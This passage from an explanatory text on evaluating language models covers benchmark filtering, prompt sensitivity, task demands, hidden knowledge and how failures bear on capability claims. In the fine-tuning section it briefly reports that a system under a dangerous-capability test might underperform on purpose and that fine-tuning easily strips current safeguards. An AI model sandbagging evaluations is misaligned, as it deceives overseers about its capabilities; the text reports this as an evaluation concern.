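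Even a correct certificate covers very little of what people usually mean by "recognises cats". If the photographer takes one step to the left, many of the numbers in the photograph change by far more than 2. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat can be certified to repeat the mistake on every nearby image. Each certificate is for one photograph. Software can calculate a new one for each photograph that arrives, but a tester still needs sampling to predict how many future photographs will get one. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks whose training started from different random seeds, so certificates do not carry over reliably from one network to another.

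A certificate is also useful only where nearby inputs should have the same answer. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a group survives, so a program that gave the same answer for all similar positions would play badly.

### Questions kept because models got them wrong

Benchmark makers often choose questions that models fail, because a test on which every model scores nearly full marks cannot show which is better. For example, contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check, and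 experts reviewed these to choose the final set.

When Phan and colleagues retested the filtering models on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They say the low scores are "partially by design". They say the scores are not zero because models answer inconsistently, so a model that got a question wrong during filtering may get it right later.

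This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary result follows an extreme one because luck contributed to the first. Suppose a model always gets 600 of 1,000 candidate questions right, has an even chance on each of another 200, and always gets the remaining 200 wrong. Its true score is 70%. If the test makers keep only the questions it fails, they will keep about 300, and the model will get about 50 of those right on a second attempt. Its score on those questions rises from 0% to about 17%, although the model has not improved.

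A new model can gain even more. If it also scores 70% on the candidates, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will score about 70% on the 300 questions that remain. It will look four times as good as the first model, although the two did equally well on the candidates. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that such tests can reward developers for making models that are different but no better.

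Models tend to fail on the same questions, which limits the advantage of a model that wasn't used to filter them. Grok 2 wasn't used to filter Humanity's Last Exam and still scored only 3.0%. On the text-only questions, o3-mini, which also wasn't used, scored 13.4%, while o1, which was, scored 7.8%. The filtering may explain some of that gap. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the exam as a legacy test and uses a set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

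Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured how much a model's score falls when it is one of the models used to filter the questions. A model's vote matters only when the other votes leave a question on the borderline, in which case the question is kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model solves it. If the same answers are used for filtering and scoring, a model's own vote can therefore never raise its score. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, where the rule kept tasks solved by fewer than half the filtering models, a model lost about 4.1 points by being one of eight voters and 0.4 by being one of 96. When Li scored the models on answers to a different format of the same tasks, being one of eight still lowered their scores by about 1.2 points.

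Selecting questions this way does not always change how models rank, though. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, describes an experiment that used six models to filter the questions and then tested a seventh on those that remained. With each model held out in turn, the filtering lowered scores by 8% to 16% but did not change the ranking of the held-out models. This filter was much milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because it removed only questions that all six models had answered correctly. A harsh filter can lower weak models' scores to the level of guessing, where their order depends largely on chance. Li found many changes in the order of such models on the questions that the benchmark MMLU-Pro had kept from an older test.

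Keeping the questions a model fails also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 2% of candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a model gets 90% of the sound questions right. It will fail nearly all the faulty questions and a tenth of the sound ones, so about 17% of the questions it fails will be faulty. Phan and colleagues used expert reviews to reduce this problem, but reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. A later audit estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. Some of those official answers may still be right, because the experts who disagreed could be mistaken.

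The filter for Humanity's Last Exam removed exact-answer questions that the models had solved, so a score of 8% does not mean that a model gets 92% of difficult academic questions wrong. Contributors were trying to defeat the models, yet fewer than one in five of their attempts produced a question that passed the filter. Reweighting the results cannot recover the failure rate in use, because the results do not include the questions that were removed. Scores on Humanity's First Exam have the same limit, since Kelly and colleagues also selected its prompts for failures.

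## Rewordings that turn a failure into a success

A model may get a question wrong in one wording and right in another. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen, who had tried many prompts on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, wrote that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model needs the knowledge to answer correctly, but a poor prompt can make it fail even when it has that knowledge. In one of Branwen's examples, GPT-3 did much better at arithmetic when the numbers had commas in them. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) likewise holds that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

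### "Yo be real"

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 answered nonsense questions as if they were sensible. It said that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. Lacker used OpenAI's default prompt for this kind of conversation, which contained five factual questions with their answers. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and every question in this text had a straight answer.

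Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added two examples of nonsense and an introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected the question about bonks. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger test, with more examples in the prompt, in which GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

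GPT-3 also picked up some accidental cues from the examples. It at first answered "How does a computer hard drive work?" with "yo be real", apparently because every example beginning with "How" had been nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed this, and the 29 includes the hard-drive question after that change. "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" also got "yo be real", and one of the nonsense examples had mentioned both rainbows and Hawaii.

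Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To test this, Davis wrote a prompt that also allowed the reply "I don't know" for meaningful questions that GPT-3 could not answer. GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, but "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

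A system that rejects whatever is unusual will do well on a mixture of common questions and obvious gibberish. Davis asked questions that were unusual but meaningful, the only kind that can distinguish such a system from one that detects nonsense. So the new prompt showed that Lacker's test had underestimated GPT-3, but the ability it revealed was narrower than it first appeared. The first half of Branwen's dictum therefore needs qualifying too, since a right answer proves that a system has knowledge only if nothing else explains the answer.

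### Answering at once or after reasoning

A larger reversal came in 2022 on a task called Web of Lies, in which a model reads a chain of statements, such as "Ann tells the truth. Bob says Ann lies. Cara says Bob tells the truth", and must decide whether the last person is truthful. When Google's PaLM models had to answer at once, they got about half the puzzles right at every size, no better than guessing. When the examples in the prompt spelled out the reasoning step by step, accuracy rose with size to nearly 100%. Someone who had seen only the first results could have concluded that larger models were no better at these puzzles.

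Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain why reasoning helps. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token, and some problems need more sequential steps than that allows. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation and lets it use its earlier results. A different wording that still demanded an immediate answer would probably have failed as well. Developers have since trained many models to reason before they answer, so testers now encounter this limitation less often.

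### Task demands

In developmental psychology, task demands are the challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability being measured. For instance, a child may know the answer but misunderstand the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) explains the idea with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds task demands.

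Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on four abilities. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared the answers that models wrote with a less demanding measure, which was whether a model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on a list. For predicting words and judging grammar, they compared the replies to a question about a piece of text with the probabilities that the model assigned to the text itself. Where the results were right or wrong answers, they measured the gap in log-odds:

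demand gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

Here a is accuracy on the easier test and b is accuracy on the harder one. A small model that scored 80% and 40% would have a gap of 1.8, and a large one that scored 90% and 80% would have a gap of 0.8.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, and the trend was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. It also shrank during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. A tester who uses only the more demanding test will therefore overestimate how far small models are behind large ones.

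Guessing may explain part of the gap for reasoning. If the only alternative is one tempting wrong answer, a model with no relevant ability will prefer the right answer about half the time, but it will almost never write the right answer unaided. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. On puzzles like this, the small models slightly preferred right answers ($1.50 here) to tempting ones ($3), but they strongly preferred answers that were neither, so their results are weak evidence of a hidden ability to solve such puzzles.

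The grammar test avoids this problem, because guessing scores 50% by either method. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates the two methods with a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". A tester can measure the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word, or ask the model in a prompt which word is most likely to come next. To answer the prompt, the model must have learned the grammar and also be able to interpret a question about language. Across six models, measuring probabilities generally gave results at least as good as prompting.

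Hu and Levy conclude that failures on such prompts are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar. Other researchers had drawn large conclusions from prompted answers, including that GPT-3 critically lacked understanding of common words. Testers cannot compare prompted answers with probabilities for many commercial models, because the companies restrict access to the probabilities.

Another task demand is to give the answer in the form the marker expects. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) restricted models to one name for each person or thing. This raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on general-knowledge questions from 32.3% to 46.0%. El Hamdani and colleagues suggest that many answers marked wrong had been right but worded differently. The restriction may also have helped by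 blocking some wrong answers.

### Are failures judged more harshly in machines?

Psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to question people's failures as well as their successes, but researchers almost always use it only to doubt language models' successes. Millière and Rathkopf consider this a bias, though they attribute it to a reasonable wish not to credit machines with human qualities too easily.

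Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching a verb to a distant subject in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

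It can be harder to decide which of a test's demands are unrelated to the ability. In some analogy puzzles, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet require counting, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. People solving the puzzles also have to keep track of positions, so a critic could say that counting is part of the task.

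Millière and Rathkopf propose to settle such cases by asking what causes the failure. If the cause lies in parts of the system that play no role in its successes, the demand is separate from the ability being tested. Applying this criterion requires more than a list of right and wrong answers. Their example of one process interfering with another also comes from studying the inside of a network. Researchers trained small networks on clock addition, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. A network could develop a general method for adding and still give wrong answers, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them.

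### Facts that a model stores but almost never states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that models contain but do not express. They put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then scored every answer and paired each right answer with each wrong one. A model's knowledge of a fact is

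K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the model's outputs, such as the probability that it will produce the answer. An internal score uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates while producing an output. Gekhman and colleagues got this score by training a simple classifier on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

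One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Google's Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, so its output probabilities ranked only three pairs correctly, and K was 0.375. The internal score ranked all eight correctly.

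On average, K was 40% higher with the internal score than with the best external one, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For about 7% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first.

Later results are mixed. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested 12 models of up to 14.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. On three benchmarks of knowledge, a readout from the hidden states was less accurate than the model's own choice of letter in every case, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points. But the readout was nearly always more accurate than comparing the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. Whether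 a model seems to be hiding knowledge therefore depends partly on how the tester collects its answers. On TruthfulQA, however, the readout was more accurate than the choice of letter for 11 of the 12 models.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states add a little information about a model's mistakes beyond what its outputs provide. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that hidden states have a clearer advantage in estimating economic statistics, especially less common ones.

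Ordinary users cannot read a model's hidden states, but they can change the context of a question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested what this achieves with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the text before it in the article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four of their questions about it correctly. Two of these questions ask for the club and two ask for the band.

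GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 26% to 34%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not otherwise known. Rephrasing a question made no significant difference, but reversing it made recall significantly worse. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the article and 74% when they reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder when the models had answers to choose from. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that appears hidden.

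### From failure to incapacity

Someone who concludes from failures that a model cannot do a task is making an argument of this form:

1. The model failed with every method that the tester tried.
2. These were real failures, and not right answers that the marking missed.
3. A model with the capability would have succeeded with at least one of the methods.
4. Therefore the model lacks the capability.

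El Hamdani and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether the failures are real, and task demands and limits on reasoning undermine the assumption that a capable model would have succeeded. That second assumption was weak for Lacker's single prompt, which gave GPT-3 no sign that a question might be nonsense. It would be much stronger if several people had tried different ways of helping the model.

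A defender of the model can always reply that a better prompt might work. No number of failures can refute this, because nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^60 prompts of twenty words. Even for UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that picks tokens at random, a critic who had seen only the outputs could not refute the reply. We can reject the reply in that case because we know UNIFORM ignores its prompt.

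The defender's claim becomes testable once it includes a limit on effort. For example, a few competent users could spend an afternoon testing the claim that "a competent user could find a working prompt within an hour". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the limit for dangerous capabilities at the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It acknowledges that elicitation can always be improved further, and leaves open how much is enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

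### When the prompt supplies the answer

If the defender finds a prompt that works, the success may still be due to the prompt rather than the system. A fixed prompt that the tester writes before drawing the queries, like the reasoning examples for Web of Lies, cannot contain their answers. It can still lead the system to rely on a misleading cue, as the "How" examples did, so the tester should include queries on which likely cues give the wrong answer.

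A success deserves more suspicion when the help given depends on the query. *ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) reports that 20% to 37% of failed first attempts, depending on the benchmark, became successes on a retry after the model received brief feedback, such as "Your previous answer was incorrect. Think more carefully." Rishav and colleagues infer that at least some of the first failures were not due to a lack of capability.

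But the feedback also contains information about the answer. On a question with four options, it rules out one, so a model guessing among the other three would be right a third of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark with four options per question, retries succeeded about 24% of the time, less than guessing would achieve. The highest rate, 37%, was on HotPotQA, where the model writes its own answer. Ruling out one wrong answer helps much less there, so this is better evidence, though some answers may have improved only in format. Rishav and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback is a confound and propose retries without it.

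Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding has a milder form of the problem, because a hundred words of an article might let a model work out a fact it had never stored. For this reason, they chose facts that are hard to guess. A further check would be to test the model on similar passages about events after its training data ends. If it completed those too, it must be inferring the answers from the passages.

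### What five failed methods show

Suppose that no method works. A tester who started with a 50% probability that the model had the capability should now lower it, by an amount that depends on how good the methods were. Let p be the starting probability and r the chance that a method reveals the capability if the model has it. If the methods are independent, and a model without the capability always fails, then

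P(capable after n failures) = p(1 − r)^n / (p(1 − r)^n + 1 − p)

If r is 40%, a capable model would fail under all five methods with probability 0.6^5, or 7.8%. For a tester who started at 50%, the probability that the model is capable falls to 0.078/1.078, or about 7%. A tester who started at 90% would still be at 41%, so two people who agree on how good the methods are can draw different conclusions from the same failures.

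The calculation changes a great deal if the methods tend to fail on the same models. Suppose every prompt of a certain type, such as those that demand an immediate answer, fails on half of all capable models. On the other half, each such prompt works 80% of the time. A single prompt then has the same 40% chance as before of revealing the capability, but further prompts of this type add very little.

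| Failed methods | Probability of capability, independent methods | Probability of capability, shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 26% | 34% |
| 5 | 7% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 33% |

The probability will not drop below a third, however many more prompts of this type fail. Trying one method that removes the obstacle they share is more useful than trying all of those prompts. For Web of Lies, that method was letting the model reason before it answered.

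The 40% is invented, but testers can estimate such a figure by trying a method on things they already know a model can do, much as the study of Wikipedia facts did for reasoning.

### Fine-tuning as a further test

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can remove obstacles that prompts leave in place. It can get a model used to the format of the test, or make it attempt a task that it usually avoids. Suppose the tester in the example still sees a 33% chance that the model has the capability after the prompts have failed. Suppose also that fine-tuning would reveal a real capability 90% of the time, even in models that no prompt could help. If the model still fails after fine-tuning, the probability drops to about 5%. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that tests for dangerous capabilities assume that a system is doing its best, but it might underperform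 on purpose.

Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have created the capability. If a model can add new pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing 50 examples, it could probably add them, or nearly so, beforehand, since 50 examples are very few to learn addition from. If it needed ten million examples, its success would be little evidence of what it could do before. A tester can check whether the examples alone teach the task by training an untrained model on them. If that model learns just as quickly, they do.

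This distinction matters less to someone worried about misuse. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can fine-tune it, and according to the Google DeepMind paper, fine-tuning easily removes current safeguards. So a claim that such a model cannot help with an attack has to cover what the model could do after any further training an attacker could afford.

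## How much scores vary across equivalent prompts

PaLM's accuracy on Web of Lies rose from chance level to nearly perfect when its prompt changed, but one extreme case doesn't show how much wording usually matters. Researchers measure that by giving a model the same queries in many equivalent prompts and comparing the scores.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes two influential early studies from 2024. Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found score gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

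### Wrong answers or rigid marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this variation came from the marking. A common way to mark multiple-choice questions is to ignore the model's reply and take the option letter with the highest probability as the next token. If the model is about to write "The answer is B", all the letters may have tiny probabilities as the next token, and which one is highest can be an accident.

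Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks using 12 prompt templates. They marked the answers both in the usual ways and with a second model, which was given the question and the right answer and judged whether the reply matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under the usual marking, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four openly available models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

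A program can also mark answers well. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent formulas, and the rankings were as stable as with the judge.

A judge's verdict can also depend on how its prompt is worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges given two versions of a prompt picked the same response both times on only seven or eight questions out of ten, depending on the judge. But those judges were choosing the better of two responses, which leaves more room for disagreement than checking a reply against a known answer. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the replies, and the people's verdicts closely matched the judge's.

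The human marking also showed that verdicts on individual questions changed with the template, even though the scores were stable. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. For GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the science benchmarks, the figure was 48%.

Vague prompts are another source of variation. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared bare prompts with ones that stated the task and the allowed answers. On multiple-choice questions, the spread between prompts averaged 20% to 30% for the bare prompts and 2% to 3% for the clear ones. All the models tested were small, and clear instructions did not help on some other tasks.

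### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions themselves in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. In the typo version, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. The quotation-mark version adds five quotation marks at each end of the text. The last column shows the worst result from three kinds of paraphrase, all written by GPT-4o.

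| Model | Original score | Typos | Quotation marks | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

Typos lowered every model's scores, while paraphrases had little effect except on GPT-5's. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made some questions easier by using more standard language. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, missing words, or split or merged words, and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer.

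GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply to the way many people use it. Its score fell by 3.6 to 5.7 points under each of ten quite different changes. One of these, adding spaces around punctuation, lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Such a uniform drop may be caused by something other than wording, such as a difference between batches of runs.

The abstract of *Brittlebench* gives a maximum drop of about 21%, which matches Llama 3.1 8B's result with quotation marks. The marking method may again explain part of the drop. Romanou and colleagues let models reason freely but counted only a letter placed inside special answer tags. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks cut this model's score from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would score higher than 11% on most multiple-choice tests, so many replies probably had no valid letter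 in the tags.

A single alteration changed the order of the six openly available models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation but only between 0.63 and 0.67 for quotation marks and added line breaks.

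### How half the variance can come from prompts when the score stays the same

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompts. They record each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The first part is large when a model gets some items right and others wrong whatever the prompt, and the second is large when changing the prompt changes whether it gets the same item right. If a model gets an item right with a share p of the prompts, the variance within that item is p(1 − p). Here is an invented example with four sums and four prompts.

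| Sum | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Share right | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 68 + 57 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2568 + 754 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4817 + 396 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | Average 0.125 |

The shares 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a variance of 0.125, and the average variance within items is also 0.125. So half of the total variance comes from the prompts, even though every prompt gives the same overall score, because gains on one sum cancel losses on another.

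Prompts can account for a large share of the variance in a model's results even when few of its answers are unstable. If a model gets 98 of 100 items right with every prompt, and the other two right with half the prompts, it scores 99% on average. The prompts account for about half of the variance because the total variance is so small.

In *Brittlebench*, the prompt share is about half for most of the openly available models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures are upper bounds, because each model answered each version of a question only once. For example, the model in the table above might get 68 + 57 right half the time with any of the four prompts, and the decomposition would count that randomness as an effect of wording.

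### How far the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from comparing overall scores with individual answers. Hua and colleagues found that rewording the template changed the overall score little, and *Brittlebench* likewise found that paraphrasing caused small changes for most models. *Brittlebench*'s variance figures are about individual answers, and Hua and colleagues' human markers also found many individual answers changing.

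Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found both patterns in the same data. They paraphrased questions from four benchmarks for 13 mostly older models, and average scores usually moved by 5 points or less. Yet Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority vote over the paraphrases, while its verdict changed on 23% of the questions. (The possible verdicts were right, wrong and not attempted, so some of these changes did not involve a right answer.)

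The way replies are marked can also change how much scores appear to vary across prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. With four prompts, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

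Hua and colleagues did not test typos or stray characters, so there could still be a real disagreement about those. Better marking would not remove all of these failures. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, splitting words in the prompt led models to copy the stray spaces into their code, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which will not run. For the multiple-choice questions, a judge could re-mark the replies to see how much of the loss comes from missing tags. Reasoning before answering reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss across three kinds of word-level change only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

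### Newer models and exact word counts

Wording may hardly matter on an easy enough test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares three kinds of prompt on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores each changed by less than two points from one kind of prompt to another. But both models scored 97% to 99%, which leaves little room for wording to make a difference.

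*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning off. The models had to answer simple questions in an exact number of words, and a program checked the count. The table gives the success rate across eleven models, where N is the required number of words.

| Instruction | Success rate |
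|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Chance explains little of this, because a second run of "Answer using exactly N words" gave 49.2%. Negative wording does not fully explain it either, because on nine of the models a positive instruction with the number at the end of the sentence scored 36.7%, against 54.9% for the standard one. Another wording, "Use no word count except N", moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth and put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first.

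The marking was strict, because any heading or introductory phrase counted towards the total, but it was the same for every wording. The results show that newer models can still be sensitive to wording on a task that is difficult for them, but not how sensitive the same models are on other kinds of task or when they reason first.

### Best, average and worst prompt

For these six instructions, the best success rate is 50%, the average is 43% and the worst is 29%. The best rate supports a claim about what someone can elicit with a well-chosen prompt. The average supports a claim about typical use if the prompts resemble the ones people write and the tester weights them by how common they are. The worst supports a claim about reliability for users who might choose any of these wordings.

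The worst score also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. When Zhan and colleagues added four more wordings, the worst score fell to about 19%. Testers should therefore report how many prompts they used and where the prompts came from, along with the scores.

Faghih and colleagues instead report the share of questions that a model gets right with at least one paraphrase, and the share it gets right with all of them. In the example with four sums, these shares are 75% and 25%, although the best and worst prompts both score 50%. The second share is useful to a company whose customers will ask the same question in different words.

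Faghih and colleagues treat the more generous count as an estimate of the knowledge a model contains, but it allows a different prompt for every question. On questions with four options, a model that guessed at random, independently for each of 12 prompts, would get at least one right answer on 97% of them. The best single prompt's score is safer evidence of a capability. But finding that prompt may not help much on a particular question. In Sadrieh's tests of small models, differences in how well prompts worked overall left an average of 54% of the sensitivity on individual examples unexplained.

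### Choosing the best prompt on the test items

Even the best single prompt's score is too high if the tester used the same items to choose the prompt, because the winner was probably lucky on them. Messing gives a formula for the expected inflation when someone picks the best of K equally good options:

inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Each Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the typical size of the chance error in one option's score. For 12 options, the first term is about 1.63.

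Suppose a tester tries 12 prompts on the same 300 sums, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with every prompt. The total variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If half of that is variation between answers to the same sum, the chance error that differs between prompts is √(0.105/300), or 1.9 points. (The difficulty of the sums drawn affects all the prompts equally, so it doesn't add to the differences between them.) On average, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 73% and the lowest-scoring about 67%, a gap of six points between equally good prompts.

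*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) describes an automatic search that produced prompts for detecting toxic online comments. Each prompt's score was its accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst, averaged over toxic and harmless comments. The best of 36 prompts beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points, but chance alone would give the best of 36 a gain of 2.7 points. On another dataset, MultiNLI, 15 prompts did significantly better than the starting prompt across the whole test, so a search can also find real improvements.

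*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends using one set of items to choose the prompt and another to measure its score. In the example with 12 equally good prompts, the prompt that scored highest would score about 70% on 300 new sums.

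## Explaining a success in order to predict untried inputs

Testing a prompt on new sums helps show whether its earlier success was luck, but a score on 300 more four-digit sums is a poor guide to how a model will handle tax returns or forty-digit numbers. To predict results on an untried kind of input, a tester needs some idea of why the model succeeds on the kinds already tried. Psychologists usually assume that a few underlying abilities produce a person's scores on many different tests, and some AI researchers make the same assumption about models. Others look inside the network to work out how it gets its answers.

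### Ability and difficulty

The earlier formula for item response theory used only a model's ability and a question's difficulty. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses a fuller version for multiple-choice questions:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the ability and b is the difficulty. The new number c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 if there are five options. The remaining number, a, is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.

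Suppose a model gets 80% of five-option questions right when their difficulty is 0 and their discrimination is 1. Since 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, the fraction in the formula must be 0.75, which makes the model's ability about 1.1. The formula then predicts a score of 43% on questions of difficulty 2 if their discrimination is still 1, and 31% if it is 2.

As *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, difficulty in this sense comes from data on how others answered a question, so the theory usually makes no prediction about a question that nobody has tried. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, mention an exception, the linear logistic test model, which calculates difficulty from features of the question. For sums, the rule might be

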